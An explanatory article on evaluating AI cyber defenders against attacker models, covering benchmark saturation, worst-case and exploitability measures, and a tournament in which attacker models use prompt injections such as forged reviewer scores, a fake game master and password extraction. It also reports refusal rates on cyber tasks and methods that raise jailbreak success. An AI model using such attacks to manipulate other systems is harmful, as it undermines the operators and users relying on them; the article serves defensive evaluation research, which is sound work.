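# Model-versus-model evaluation of AI cyber defenders

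## Fixed cyber tests and what they leave out

A cyber evaluation tests what an AI model can do in computer security. The tester connects the model to a scaffold (the software that provides its tools, memory and instructions), gives it a task on isolated machines and scores the outcome. Most of these tests measure attack, meaning whether the model can break into a system. Fewer measure defence, which involves hardening a system, watching it for intruders and repairing what they damage. A model that defends a system is a defender model, and one that tries to compromise it is an attacker model.

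Anyone putting a defender model in charge of a network wants to know how often it will fail there. The usual evidence is its score on a fixed benchmark, a set of tasks, attacks or recorded logs that testers choose in advance and that does not react to the defender. Model-versus-model evaluation replaces the fixed set with an attacker model and runs the two models against each other. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on how much a fixed score leaves out.

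### Challenges, ranges and logs

Capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises come from human hacking competitions. The organiser hides a short string, the flag, behind a security weakness, and a player submits the string to show that they exploited the weakness. In a typical cryptography task, the player receives an encrypted message and the flawed program that produced it, and the flag is the decrypted message. Cybench, a benchmark that AI companies use widely, gathers about 40 CTF tasks from four competitions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave each model a command line and Python in a sealed environment, allowed three submissions per task and ran every task three times. Nobody patches the flaw or cuts the connection while the model works.

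A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an attacker has to chain many such successes together. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, describes a range called "The Last Ones". AISI built it to imitate a corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them all. The score is the number of steps completed, and it depends on the attack budget, meaning the attempts, tokens, time and money that the attacker may use. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, ten times as many tokens produced gains of up to 59%.

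Both of these examples test attackers. One way to test a defender is to give it the records an attack left behind. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses recordings of 106 real attack procedures to build databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log entries, with the times shifted and the names disguised. The defender model gets no questions or hints. It searches the database and flags the exact times of events it considers malicious, and the scorer compares these with an answer key derived from Sigma rules, a public format for describing suspicious log entries. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to flag at least half the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour. Opus 4.6 did this in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did it in none.

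Suppose the defender finds, early in such a log, the moment when the intruder stole a password. On a live network, it could lock the account, and the intruder would have to give up or try something else. In the database, the later entries stay the same whatever the defender does, because the attack finished before the test began. The defender can also see the whole campaign at once, which is impossible during a live attack. The test therefore measures how well the defender recognizes an attack, which is only part of defending against one.

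Even for recognition, scores differ widely between log tests. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* from 57 tables of logs from a Microsoft cloud environment. They linked the evidence into graphs and had language models write 7,542 questions. Each question gives one point on a graph as background and has another as its answer. Kassianik and colleagues used BOTS v1, a public investigation exercise from the software company Splunk, with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. It is newer than the model that scored 3.8% on the *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, but the format probably explains more of the gap. The defender already knows from a question about an incident that something happened and roughly what to look for, and for 23 of the 31 questions the testers also supplied context from earlier ones.

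Some of that 93.9% may also reflect memorization, since the exercise has been public since 2017. When Kassianik and colleagues removed the logs and all tools, Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points from the wording of the questions, and 74.8% when it also had the earlier questions and answers. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6% from the wording, so no single adjustment would correct every model's score. The 3.8% warrants caution for a different reason. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* identifies Kumar as chief executive of Simbian, which sells an automated security platform and so stands to benefit from a finding that off-the-shelf models fail at threat hunting.

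### How close CTF scores are to the ceiling

The problem with fixed tests of attacking ability is that models have nearly saturated them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that solve rates on capture-the-flag (CTF) benchmarks rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. It cites *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), an earlier collection of benchmarks from the same company, Alias Robotics. In CAIBench's own results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of a set of 23 basic challenges but only 46% of Cybench, so the harder set still had room to measure improvement in late 2025.

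Anthropic considers the Cybench benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues quote 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic's documentation of that model. A page of notes titled *Cybench*, on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists 100% for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the 35 tasks that Anthropic runs. It is unclear why the two figures for Opus 4.6 differ, but a different set-up could explain it.

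In the results that Kassianik and colleagues published in July 2026, the Cybench scores of several of the strongest models mainly reflect whether the provider's safeguards let the task through. The testers counted refusals as failures. GPT-5.5 came first with 94.1%, under a cap of $2.10 per run, and by their figures all 7 failures in its 117 runs were refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra scored only 65.8%, but 39 of its 40 failures were refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 9.4% to 87.2% between two sets of runs, one before and one after the testers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, though the testers do not credit the check alone. An attacker can avoid such refusals by using an open-weight model like DeepSeek v4 Flash, which refused nothing and solved 86.4%.

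AISI's own CTF suite contains harder tasks, and models still had some room to improve on it in spring 2026. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. About a year later, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of them and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 had already reached 99% on the practitioner tasks.

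Near-ties like these lead to disputes. Anthropic presented the Mythos models as a leap in cyber capability, and sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview across a range of benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts. Two models that score near the top of a test may be equally able or may differ greatly on harder tasks, and their scores are consistent with either. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, said the company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated". Armadin sells continuous testing by AI agents, so Slater has something to gain from that conclusion, but it agrees with the published numbers.

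The low and disputed scores on log tests show that no model has saturated the tests of defence. But saturated CTFs affect defenders indirectly, because a score near the maximum no longer indicates how strong the strongest attackers are, and a defender model may have to face them.

### Ranges with nobody defending them

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built its ranges as harder tests because earlier ones had become too easy. It cautions that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model under test is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. When Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems whose network the attacker can already access. It said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

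An unmonitored range has no defenders and no penalty for noisy behaviour, so an attacker model can try one thing after another and use up only tokens and time. On a monitored network, the same behaviour might give the model away within minutes, or it might go unnoticed if the people or models on watch are poor at their job. Completing an unmonitored range shows that a route through the network exists and that the model can follow it undisturbed, but not whether a defender would have noticed.

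Adding defences makes tests more realistic, but AISI says it is changing its tests mainly for measurement reasons. It expects that environments without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models or to track trends, so it plans ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time incident response. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, from The Decoder, reports that a later version of Mythos has since completed both of AISI's existing ranges, which supports this expectation.

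AISI wants to use defences as an obstacle so that it can keep measuring attackers. The same setup can also measure defenders, with the attacker as the obstacle, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have already run defender and attacker models on the same ranges. What such a test can establish depends on the kind of attacker it includes.

### Fixed tasks, scripts and learned models

A defender under test can face a fixed task, a branching script, or a learned model. People call all three an "attack", which hides how much they differ.

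A fixed task gives every defender the same items, such as the Windows logs described above or a list of known attacks that the tester replays in order. This makes the test easy to repeat and the scores easy to compare. The defender's actions don't affect the next item.

An attack script can react to a defender, but only in ways its author wrote in advance. It may move to another machine if the current one stops responding, for example, so two defenders can see different attacks from the same script. If a defender does something the author did not foresee, a human attacker would look for another way in, but the script may have no instruction for what to do next. The scorer will then count the defence as successful.

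A learned model chooses each action based on the result of the last one instead of following a list of branches, so it can respond to a defence that nobody planned for. But two runs from the same starting point can take different courses, so a single run is weak evidence about either side.

Learned attackers also differ in how they act. For years, researchers have pitted agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) against each other. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that these agents choose from abstract actions in a simulation and that their skill does not transfer to real infrastructure. An attacker built on a language model types commands into real machines. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran 20-minute matches between language-model agents in CAIBench, with one attacking and one defending agent on each side.

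Not every learned model is an adaptive attacker, meaning one that changes what it does in response to the defence it faces. A language model that gets only one attempt, or never sees how the defence reacted, may behave much like a fixed task. A vendor's claim to have tested a defender "against AI attackers" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows what the attacker could see and how many attempts it had.

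### The argument

The case against relying on fixed scores rests on three premises.

1. A defender's failure rate depends on which attacker it meets.
2. An attacker that can respond to the defence finds attacks that a fixed set omits.
3. Attackers change during the time in which people rely on a score.

If these hold, a score on a fixed benchmark does not bound the defender's failure rate in use.

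A fixed benchmark measures how often its attacks get past a defender, both on average and for the most successful attack. Attackers in actual use can choose from a larger set, which includes the benchmark's attacks and many others, and some of those others may succeed more often. The highest success rate in the benchmark is therefore a lower bound on the defender's worst-case failure rate, but the test gives no upper bound. This makes a bad score stronger evidence against a defender than a good score is in its favour.

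A defender's average score on a fixed benchmark may not predict how often it will fail in use, because that depends on which attacks real attackers choose. A defender that stops 95 of 100 benchmark attacks every time and always misses the other five has a failure rate of 5%. It will fail at the same rate in use if attackers choose attacks in the benchmark's proportions. If they never use the five, it will do better than its score. If one attacker discovers one of the five and repeats it, the defender will fail every time.

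The premises also rule out easy repairs. If premise 1 were the only problem, a tester could fix it by naming the attacker alongside the score. But premise 2 implies that a longer list of attacks would not close the gap, and premise 3 implies that even a test against a responsive attacker goes out of date. All three are empirical claims that could be false, or true but with effects too small to matter. The following sections compare them with experimental results.

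## A defender's score depends on the attacker it meets

If premise 1 is true, a defender's score should change a lot when only the attacker changes. This happened when *Active Attacks* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, against six automated attackers. Before any extra safety training, the model resisted 98.6% of attempts by an attacker that worked from examples in its prompt, but only 9.7% of attempts by an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method. Its average across all six attackers was 45.6%, which isn't close to its score against any of them.

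Those attackers were trying to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, and there is less evidence from attacks on networks. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared attacker models on a set of cyber ranges called MHBench, only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack, so they used it as the attacker in all their later experiments there. Another model, alias2-mini, captured no flags in any scenario, so any defender would have looked perfect against it.

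### Averages and maxima

Let L(d, a) be the attack success rate of attacker a against defender d, meaning the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches its goal. Here d covers everything on the defending side, including the model, its prompt and its tools, and a covers the complete method of attack, including the model and scaffold that carry it out.

A fixed benchmark contains a selection of attacks, each with a weight w(a), and the weights add up to 1. The defender's score is its weighted average loss, the sum of w(a) × L(d, a) over the selected attacks. An attacker that is free to choose and can find out what works will instead use the attack with the highest L(d, a) within its attack budget, so the defender's loss will be that maximum.

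The average can't exceed this maximum, M, provided that the attacker has the resources for every attack in the benchmark. Each L(d, a) in the benchmark is at most M, so the weighted sum is at most the sum of w(a) × M, which equals M. The average reaches M only if every attack with nonzero weight does as much damage as the worst one.

If the benchmark includes an attack that exceeds the attacker's budget, the average success rate may be higher than any the attacker can achieve. A tester can also underestimate the success rate by searching for the strongest attack and missing it. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read. Against some weak defences, its search did slightly worse than a fixed attack that inserted a blunt command. A real attacker could try both and keep whichever worked better, so its success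 rate is at least the higher of the two.

Testing a defence against more attacks can raise the highest success rate recorded against it, but never lower it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) recorded the highest success rate against each defence, first among a fixed set of attacks and then among a set that adapted to the defence. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

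A gap between average and maximum does the most harm when it changes which defender looks better. Here are invented attack success rates for two defenders and three attackers:

| | A0 (the fixed test) | A1 | A2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| D2 | 15% | 25% | 30% | 30% |

An attacker with a free choice will use A1 against D1 and succeed in 60% of attempts. Its best option against D2 is A2, which succeeds in 30%. A buyer who looks only at the fixed test will still choose D1, because D1 loses a third as often as D2 in that test.

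*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found much the same thing when it tested defences for AI agents that operate websites. On one of its two agents, a fixed attack succeeded 15.9% of the time against the SnapGuard defence and 70.4% of the time against DeAction. An adaptive attack succeeded 80.6% of the time against SnapGuard and 74.1% against DeAction. SnapGuard looked much safer than DeAction under the fixed attack but was slightly less safe under the adaptive one, where neither was reliable.

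### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, the best response to a defender is the most damaging attack available against it. In the table, that is A1 for D1 and A2 for D2.

A worst case of 30% may be close to the best that any defender can achieve. Exploitability measures the avoidable part of a defender's worst-case loss, which is that loss minus the lowest worst-case loss that any available defence could achieve. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it the same way for games such as poker, as the gap between what the best possible strategy guarantees and what a player gets against an opponent who best exploits that player's strategy.

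An operator may need to mix defenders to get the lowest worst-case attack success rate. If the operator picks a defender at random for each attack, using D1 with probability 1/9 and D2 with probability 8/9, A1 succeeds at a rate of 1/9 × 60% + 8/9 × 25% = 28.9%. A2 succeeds at the same rate, 1/9 × 20% + 8/9 × 30% = 28.9%, and A0 succeeds less often than either. Using D1 more often would raise A1's success rate, and using it less often would raise A2's, so no other mixture of the two has a lower worst case. The exploitability of D1 is therefore 60 − 28.9 = 31.1 percentage points, and that of D2 is 30 − 28.9 = 1.1 percentage points.

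The mixture works only if the attacker can't tell which defender it is facing. If it could, it would use A1 against D1 and A2 against D2, and succeed 33.3% of the time. The operator would then do better with D2 alone. The 28.9% figure also assumes that D1 and D2 are the only defenders available. A better third defender would lower that figure and raise the exploitability of D1 and D2, even though neither had changed.

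A player can be very strong and still highly exploitable. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These opponents won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

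The strongest attacker in general may not be the most dangerous one for a particular defender. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable agent against a poor one in a small version of poker. The nearly unexploitable agent won only 30% of what a best response could have won. For the same reason, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random can't be exploited but only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. So testing a defender against the most capable attacker model on the market doesn't establish the defender's worst case.

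### Why one rating per side fails

Leaderboards usually reduce a table of results to one number per competitor. The best-known method is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that the language-model leaderboard Chatbot Arena has also used it. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the first beats the second is 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means predicted odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve, but the analyst fits all the ratings to the full set of results at once.

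These ratings are additive in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that an attack succeeds. The log-odds must equal the attacker's rating minus the defender's, up to a scale factor. Replacing a weak attacker with a strong one must therefore raise the log-odds by the same amount against every defender.

In the invented table, replacing A0 with A1 raises D1's losses from 5% to 60%, an increase of 3.35 in log-odds. D2's losses rise from 15% to 25%, an increase of only 0.64. On the Elo scale, A1 is about 582 points stronger than A0 against D1 but about 110 points stronger against D2, so no single rating for A1 can be right for both defenders.

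One can still fit ratings to the table. If every pair meets equally often, the best fit puts D2 slightly ahead of D1 because D2 loses less overall. The fitted ratings predict that A0 will beat D1 11% of the time and D2 9% of the time, but the true rates are 5% and 15%. They also get the order wrong for A2, so someone who relied on them would choose the wrong defender against two of the three attackers.

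The underlying problem is intransitivity. A set of players is transitive if, whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. Rock-paper-scissors is intransitive. All three moves get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts even odds for games whose outcome is certain. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo can reproduce the true probabilities if and only if, for any three players, the log-odds of a beating b, b beating c and c beating a add up to zero.

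Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network beat a version that used its policy network 70% of the time. The policy version beat the program Zen every time, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. When they gave each program two extra numbers to represent the cycle, the predicted favourite was correct in all three.

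Cycles of this kind can't appear directly in a cyber test because attackers don't play against attackers. The equivalent is that the defenders' ranking changes with the attacker, as it does for D1 and D2. Balduzzi and colleagues also cover this case, by treating a benchmark's tasks as players. They show that averages fully describe a table of scores only if every score equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty. Averaging discards any remainder, which is specific to the pairing of agent and task.

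Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when their matchups are transitive (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022, *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*). Suppose the best of three players beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. If all pairs play equally often, the second player wins more games than the first and gets the highest rating, despite losing most of its games against the first.

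Ratings and averages also depend on which agents take part. D1 and D2 have average losses of 28.3% and 23.3% over the three attackers, so D2 is ahead. If the tester adds two attackers that behave just like A0, the averages become 19% and 20%, and D1 is ahead even though neither defender has changed. To address this, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which takes its weights from the equilibrium of a game in which one side picks the agents and the other picks the tasks. In the invented table, A0 gets no weight, A1 gets 2/9 and A2 gets 7/9, so adding copies of A0 does not change the weighted averages.

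But D1 and D2 then tie at 28.9%, even though D1's worst case is twice as bad. Nash averaging fixes the duplicate problem but doesn't measure exploitability. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticizes it on other grounds, calling its choice of weights "adversarial task selection" and reporting some counter-intuitive results.

Leaderboards for current language models have the same weakness. In the *CodeClash* benchmark (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote programs that competed in six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating but ranked fourth at poker, 351 points behind GPT-5.

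### A tournament with three attackers and three defenders

To find out whether real defenders' scores depend on the attacker, a tester has to run every defender against every attacker. Some model-versus-model arenas use only one attacker. *ACEA* (2026), for example, ran a single attacker against four defences. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, which gives nine pairings.

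The tournament has 21 scenarios, each giving the defender a set role, such as reviewing code or running a home-automation system. The attacker writes part of the text that the defender reads, and wins if a program finds that the defender's output breaks a specific rule. A battle lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies, but the defender doesn't remember earlier rounds. Each pairing of attacker and defender fought five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. The logs are dated April 2026.

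The defenders had no tools and no network to protect, so the tournament measures whether an attacker can talk a model into a mistake. Cyber defenders have to withstand other kinds of attack too, but this one is relevant because a model that monitors a network reads log entries and files that an intruder may have written.

| Defender | Opus 4.6 attacking | GPT-5.4 attacking | Gemini 2.5 Pro attacking | Average | Highest |
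|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 9.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.0% | 6.7% | 22.9% | 16.8% | 22.9% |

The choice of attacker changes Opus's loss rate by a factor of five and also changes how the defenders compare. Gemini and GPT-5.4 have the same loss rate when GPT-5.4 attacks, but Gemini loses more than three times as often as GPT-5.4 when Gemini attacks. An additive rating can't reproduce this pattern, although the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain with only 105 battles per cell. But Gemini never does better than either rival in these totals, and the difference between the averages for Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance. The totals support premise 1 about how much a score can move, but they show no clear reversal like the one between D1 and D2.

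The reversals appear in individual scenarios. In one, the defender is a coding assistant whose context includes a previous user's password. In another, the defender decides whether to accept conference papers, and the attacker slips forged reviewer scores into an author's rebuttal. A follow-up in July used Opus as the attacker and ran 60 battles per defender in each scenario. As a defender, Opus gave away the password in 38 battles, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini. Opus never fell for the forged scores, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Gemini did so in 47 battles. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios because the gaps had looked large in the first results, and choosing scenarios this way would normally exaggerate the gaps. But the same pattern appeared in a separate replication with all three attackers.

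Opus and Gemini are both easy targets for an attacker who can choose between the two tricks, but for different reasons. If the deployed model only reviews papers, the password weakness doesn't matter and Opus is clearly the better choice.

On the replication's forged-scores task, Gemini as defender lost 15 of 20 battles to Gemini, 11 of 20 to Opus and none of 20 to GPT-5.4, so a tester using only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have found no weakness. Refusals may explain part of the difference, since Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model can only discover attacks that it doesn't refuse to write.

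But GPT-5.4 wasn't the weakest attacker in every scenario. In one, the defender runs a shop in a game and the attacker poses as the game's master. GPT-5.4 won all five of its battles against Gemini there in the original tournament, while Opus won none. Opus later won 10 of 15 more battles against Gemini in that scenario, so zero wins in five battles is poor evidence that an attack can't work. The ranking of attackers can also depend on the defender's training. *MAGIC* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other. The trained attacker did much better than the untrained one against ordinary models, but most of that advantage disappeared against the defender it had trained with.

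Jain and colleagues also ran, in effect, a fixed benchmark. They took the attacker's inputs from 62 successful attacks and replayed each sequence unchanged three times against every defender. Sequences that had first worked against Opus beat Opus in 44% of trials and Gemini in 8%. Sequences that had first worked against Gemini beat Gemini in 74% of trials and Opus in 3%. So Opus looks far weaker or far stronger than Gemini depending on which of the two the attacks had first worked against. A benchmark built from successful attacks on one company's model may be unfair to that model for the same reason.

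#### Changing the prompt

L(d, a) also depends on the defender's instructions. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' prompts, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. In six scenarios with Opus attacking, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270.

Nearly all of the clear improvement was against attacks that relied on false authority. Forged reviewer scores succeeded 13 times in 45 battles without the paragraph and never with it, and the fake game master went from 10 successes to none. The password attack succeeded 18 times either way, presumably because it doesn't depend on contradicting anything.

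Gemini gained the most from the added paragraph in the prompt. Its losses over the six scenarios fell from 58 of 90 battles to 27, while GPT-5.4's fell from 28 to 24 and Opus's from 24 to 19. Gemini went from losing about twice as often as GPT-5.4 to losing only slightly more often. A buyer who compared the models without this paragraph would mostly have measured a problem that one edit to the prompt could fix.

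A defender's score also depends on the attacker's scaffold. Jain and colleagues also held a competition in which every team used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own attacking or defending scaffold. In 17,584 scored battles, success rates differed by up to 23.3 percentage points between attacking scaffolds and up to 26.5 points between defending ones. Naming the attacker's model alongside a score is therefore not enough to identify the attacker.

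### Evidence against the premise

In the competition, however, the organisers' own defender lost most in nearly the same scenarios as the other teams' defenders did on average, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Among defenders built on the same model, much of the variation came from some scenarios being harder for all of them, so an additive rating might work tolerably well for such defenders.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) challenges this claim more directly. It tested four defending agents in simulated network attacks, for 100 episodes with each variant of the attacker. Two of the agents used reinforcement learning, one followed simple rules and one did nothing. The attacker's policy had no significant effect on the defenders' results. The only factor with a significant effect was noise, a 1% rate of false alarms and missed detections.

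Without noise, the two best defenders almost instantly disabled the machine through which the attacker had entered, so what the attacker would have done next hardly mattered. But the lack of an effect held across the noisy runs too, so fast eviction can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the attackers were too similar, or too limited by the simulated actions open to them. Either way, premise 1 holds only when the attacker has enough time and options for its choices to matter.

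### Attackers who don't find the best response

One objection to worst-case measures is that real attackers aren't optimal. They have limited time and don't know each attack's success rate, and many reuse whatever worked before. An average over the attacks people actually use may therefore predict a defender's losses better than a maximum that no attacker reaches.

If attackers use only A0 and A1, D1 loses less than D2 overall as long as A1 makes up less than two ninths (about 22%) of the attacks. An operator who is confident that A1 will stay that rare should prefer D1, despite its worst case of 60%. However, attackers who notice that A1 works will probably use it more.

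A better reply is to limit the best response to the most damaging attack the tester can find within a stated number of attempts, tokens, hours and dollars. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which concerns attempts to strip the safeguards out of a model's weights, similarly subtracts the cost of an attack from the attacker's payoff. The attacker sees the defence first and then spends more only if the extra success is worth it. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model of attacks on language models and finds that the attacker has an inherent advantage.

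The number of rounds an attacker gets can greatly change a defender's score. If Jain and colleagues had stopped every battle after one round, Opus and GPT-5.4 would have lost no battles and Gemini about 1%. Opus had lost more battles than GPT-5.4 after three rounds but fewer after 15, although neither difference is large enough to rank them. The attackers' success rate was still rising when the battles ended.

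The ranking of attackers can also change with the number of attempts each one gets. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compared two ways of getting a language model to break its rules. DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time with a single response per goal, while an attack that kept rewriting its prompt succeeded 64% of the time with five parallel streams of attempts. When DeepInception got five responses and the rewriting attack got one stream, the rates were 66% and 16%. Giving both attacks the same number of responses still wouldn't have equalized their budgets, because the rewriting attack makes extra model calls to revise and evaluate its prompts.

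Limiting the attacker's budget makes the worst case more realistic, but the result no longer covers attackers with larger budgets, and the tester has to estimate what budget real attackers have. The search may also miss the best attack within the limit. Timbers and colleagues trained a network to look for best responses, and they describe its results as a lower bound on exploitability. In chess, the network could beat an early version of the agent they were testing but not later ones. They suspect that it never beat the later versions by chance and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure therefore doesn't show that those versions had no weakness. When an attacker model finds no weakness in a defender, the strength of that evidence depends on how the model searched.

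Exploitability alone is a crude measure of a defender. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who has one losing line with a player who always resigns. Both lose every game against a best response, so they are equally exploitable, even though the first is the stronger player. They suggest also measuring how hard a player is to exploit. Giving their Go agent more time to search made it take significantly longer to exploit, but it was eventually exploited at every setting. For a cyber defender, the equivalent measure is a curve of L(d, a) against the attack budget.

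Such a curve should separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it. Wang and colleagues had to train an AI opponent to find KataGo's weakness, but human experts could then learn the method and consistently beat superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. Similarly, a cyber defender may withstand attackers who would have to discover an attack themselves, but lose to attackers who have read about it.

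## How an attacker model adapts to a defence

According to Premise 2, an attacker who can respond to a defence finds attacks that a fixed set omits. The attacker can respond in four main ways, which require different access to the defender.

| Kind of adaptation | What the attacker does | What it needs to know about the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Tries again after a failure | Only whether an attempt worked |
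| Reaction within one intrusion | Chooses its next action by what the defence has just done | The visible effects of the defender's actions, such as a closed connection |
| Search across intrusions | Keeps the attacks that came closest and revises them | The results of many attempts on the same defender, preferably including how close each one came |
| Training against a frozen copy | Updates the attacker's own weights until it wins | A copy of the defender that stays the same for as long as the training takes |

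Few attackers will get access to the operator's own installation. But if the defender is a commercial or open-weight model, an attacker can rent or download the same model and practise against it.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attacker makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of success. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, this probability is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100.

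Attempts are often not independent, because some situations are much harder for the defender than others. If the defender loses 4% of attempts in half of its scenarios and never loses in the other half, its average loss rate is still 2%. But after 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have broken only about 49% of them, because half can't be broken. When p is an average over scenarios, such differences always make the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k too high, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. In the extreme case, where a defender always gives the same response to the same input, repeating an attack doesn't change the result.

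The formula can also underestimate the total when p is taken from first attempts, because an attacker that learns from its failures is more likely to succeed on later attempts.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, shows how far the results of repeated attacks can depart from independence. In one test, an automated attacker used prompt injection and made 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned at length before acting, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. In a similar coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios, compared with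 about 27 expected under the same assumptions.

For an older model, the gap grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

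Repetition alone is weak support for premise 2, because a tester can measure its effect with a fixed set of attacks. The Opus 5 card also does this, using 1,130 attacks from a public competition that had worked on several models to estimate how often an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. Between one attempt and 15, the success rate rises from 0.2% to 2.0% for Opus 5 and from 3.1% to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some.) Curves like these are more informative than a single average, but they only cover attacks that somebody had already collected.

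### Reacting during an intrusion

An attacker can react to a defender it has never faced before, but only if it can see what the defence is doing. The tournament in *Adaptive Adversaries* allowed this, but its results don't separate the effect of reacting from the effect of trying again, because each further round also gave the attacker another attempt.

*Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) studied how attackers react to a defence in a simulated network. Each attacker was a small set of rules, not an AI model. The defender kept changing the operating system on a machine. An attack tool made for one system worked on another with a probability equal to the similarity of the two systems' code. At each step, the attacker saw which system was active and whether its last attack had worked, then chose which tool to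 invest in. It earned a reward only after three successes in a row. Between games, the best rule sets survived and recombined, for 100 generations, so the attacker also searched for better strategies across intrusions.

Winterrose and colleagues compared two schedules. One picked the next system at random from five, without immediate repeats. The other rotated through Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD, an order meant to make the code of consecutive systems differ as much as possible. FreeBSD has a similarity of only 3–4% to each of the others, which are all versions of Linux.

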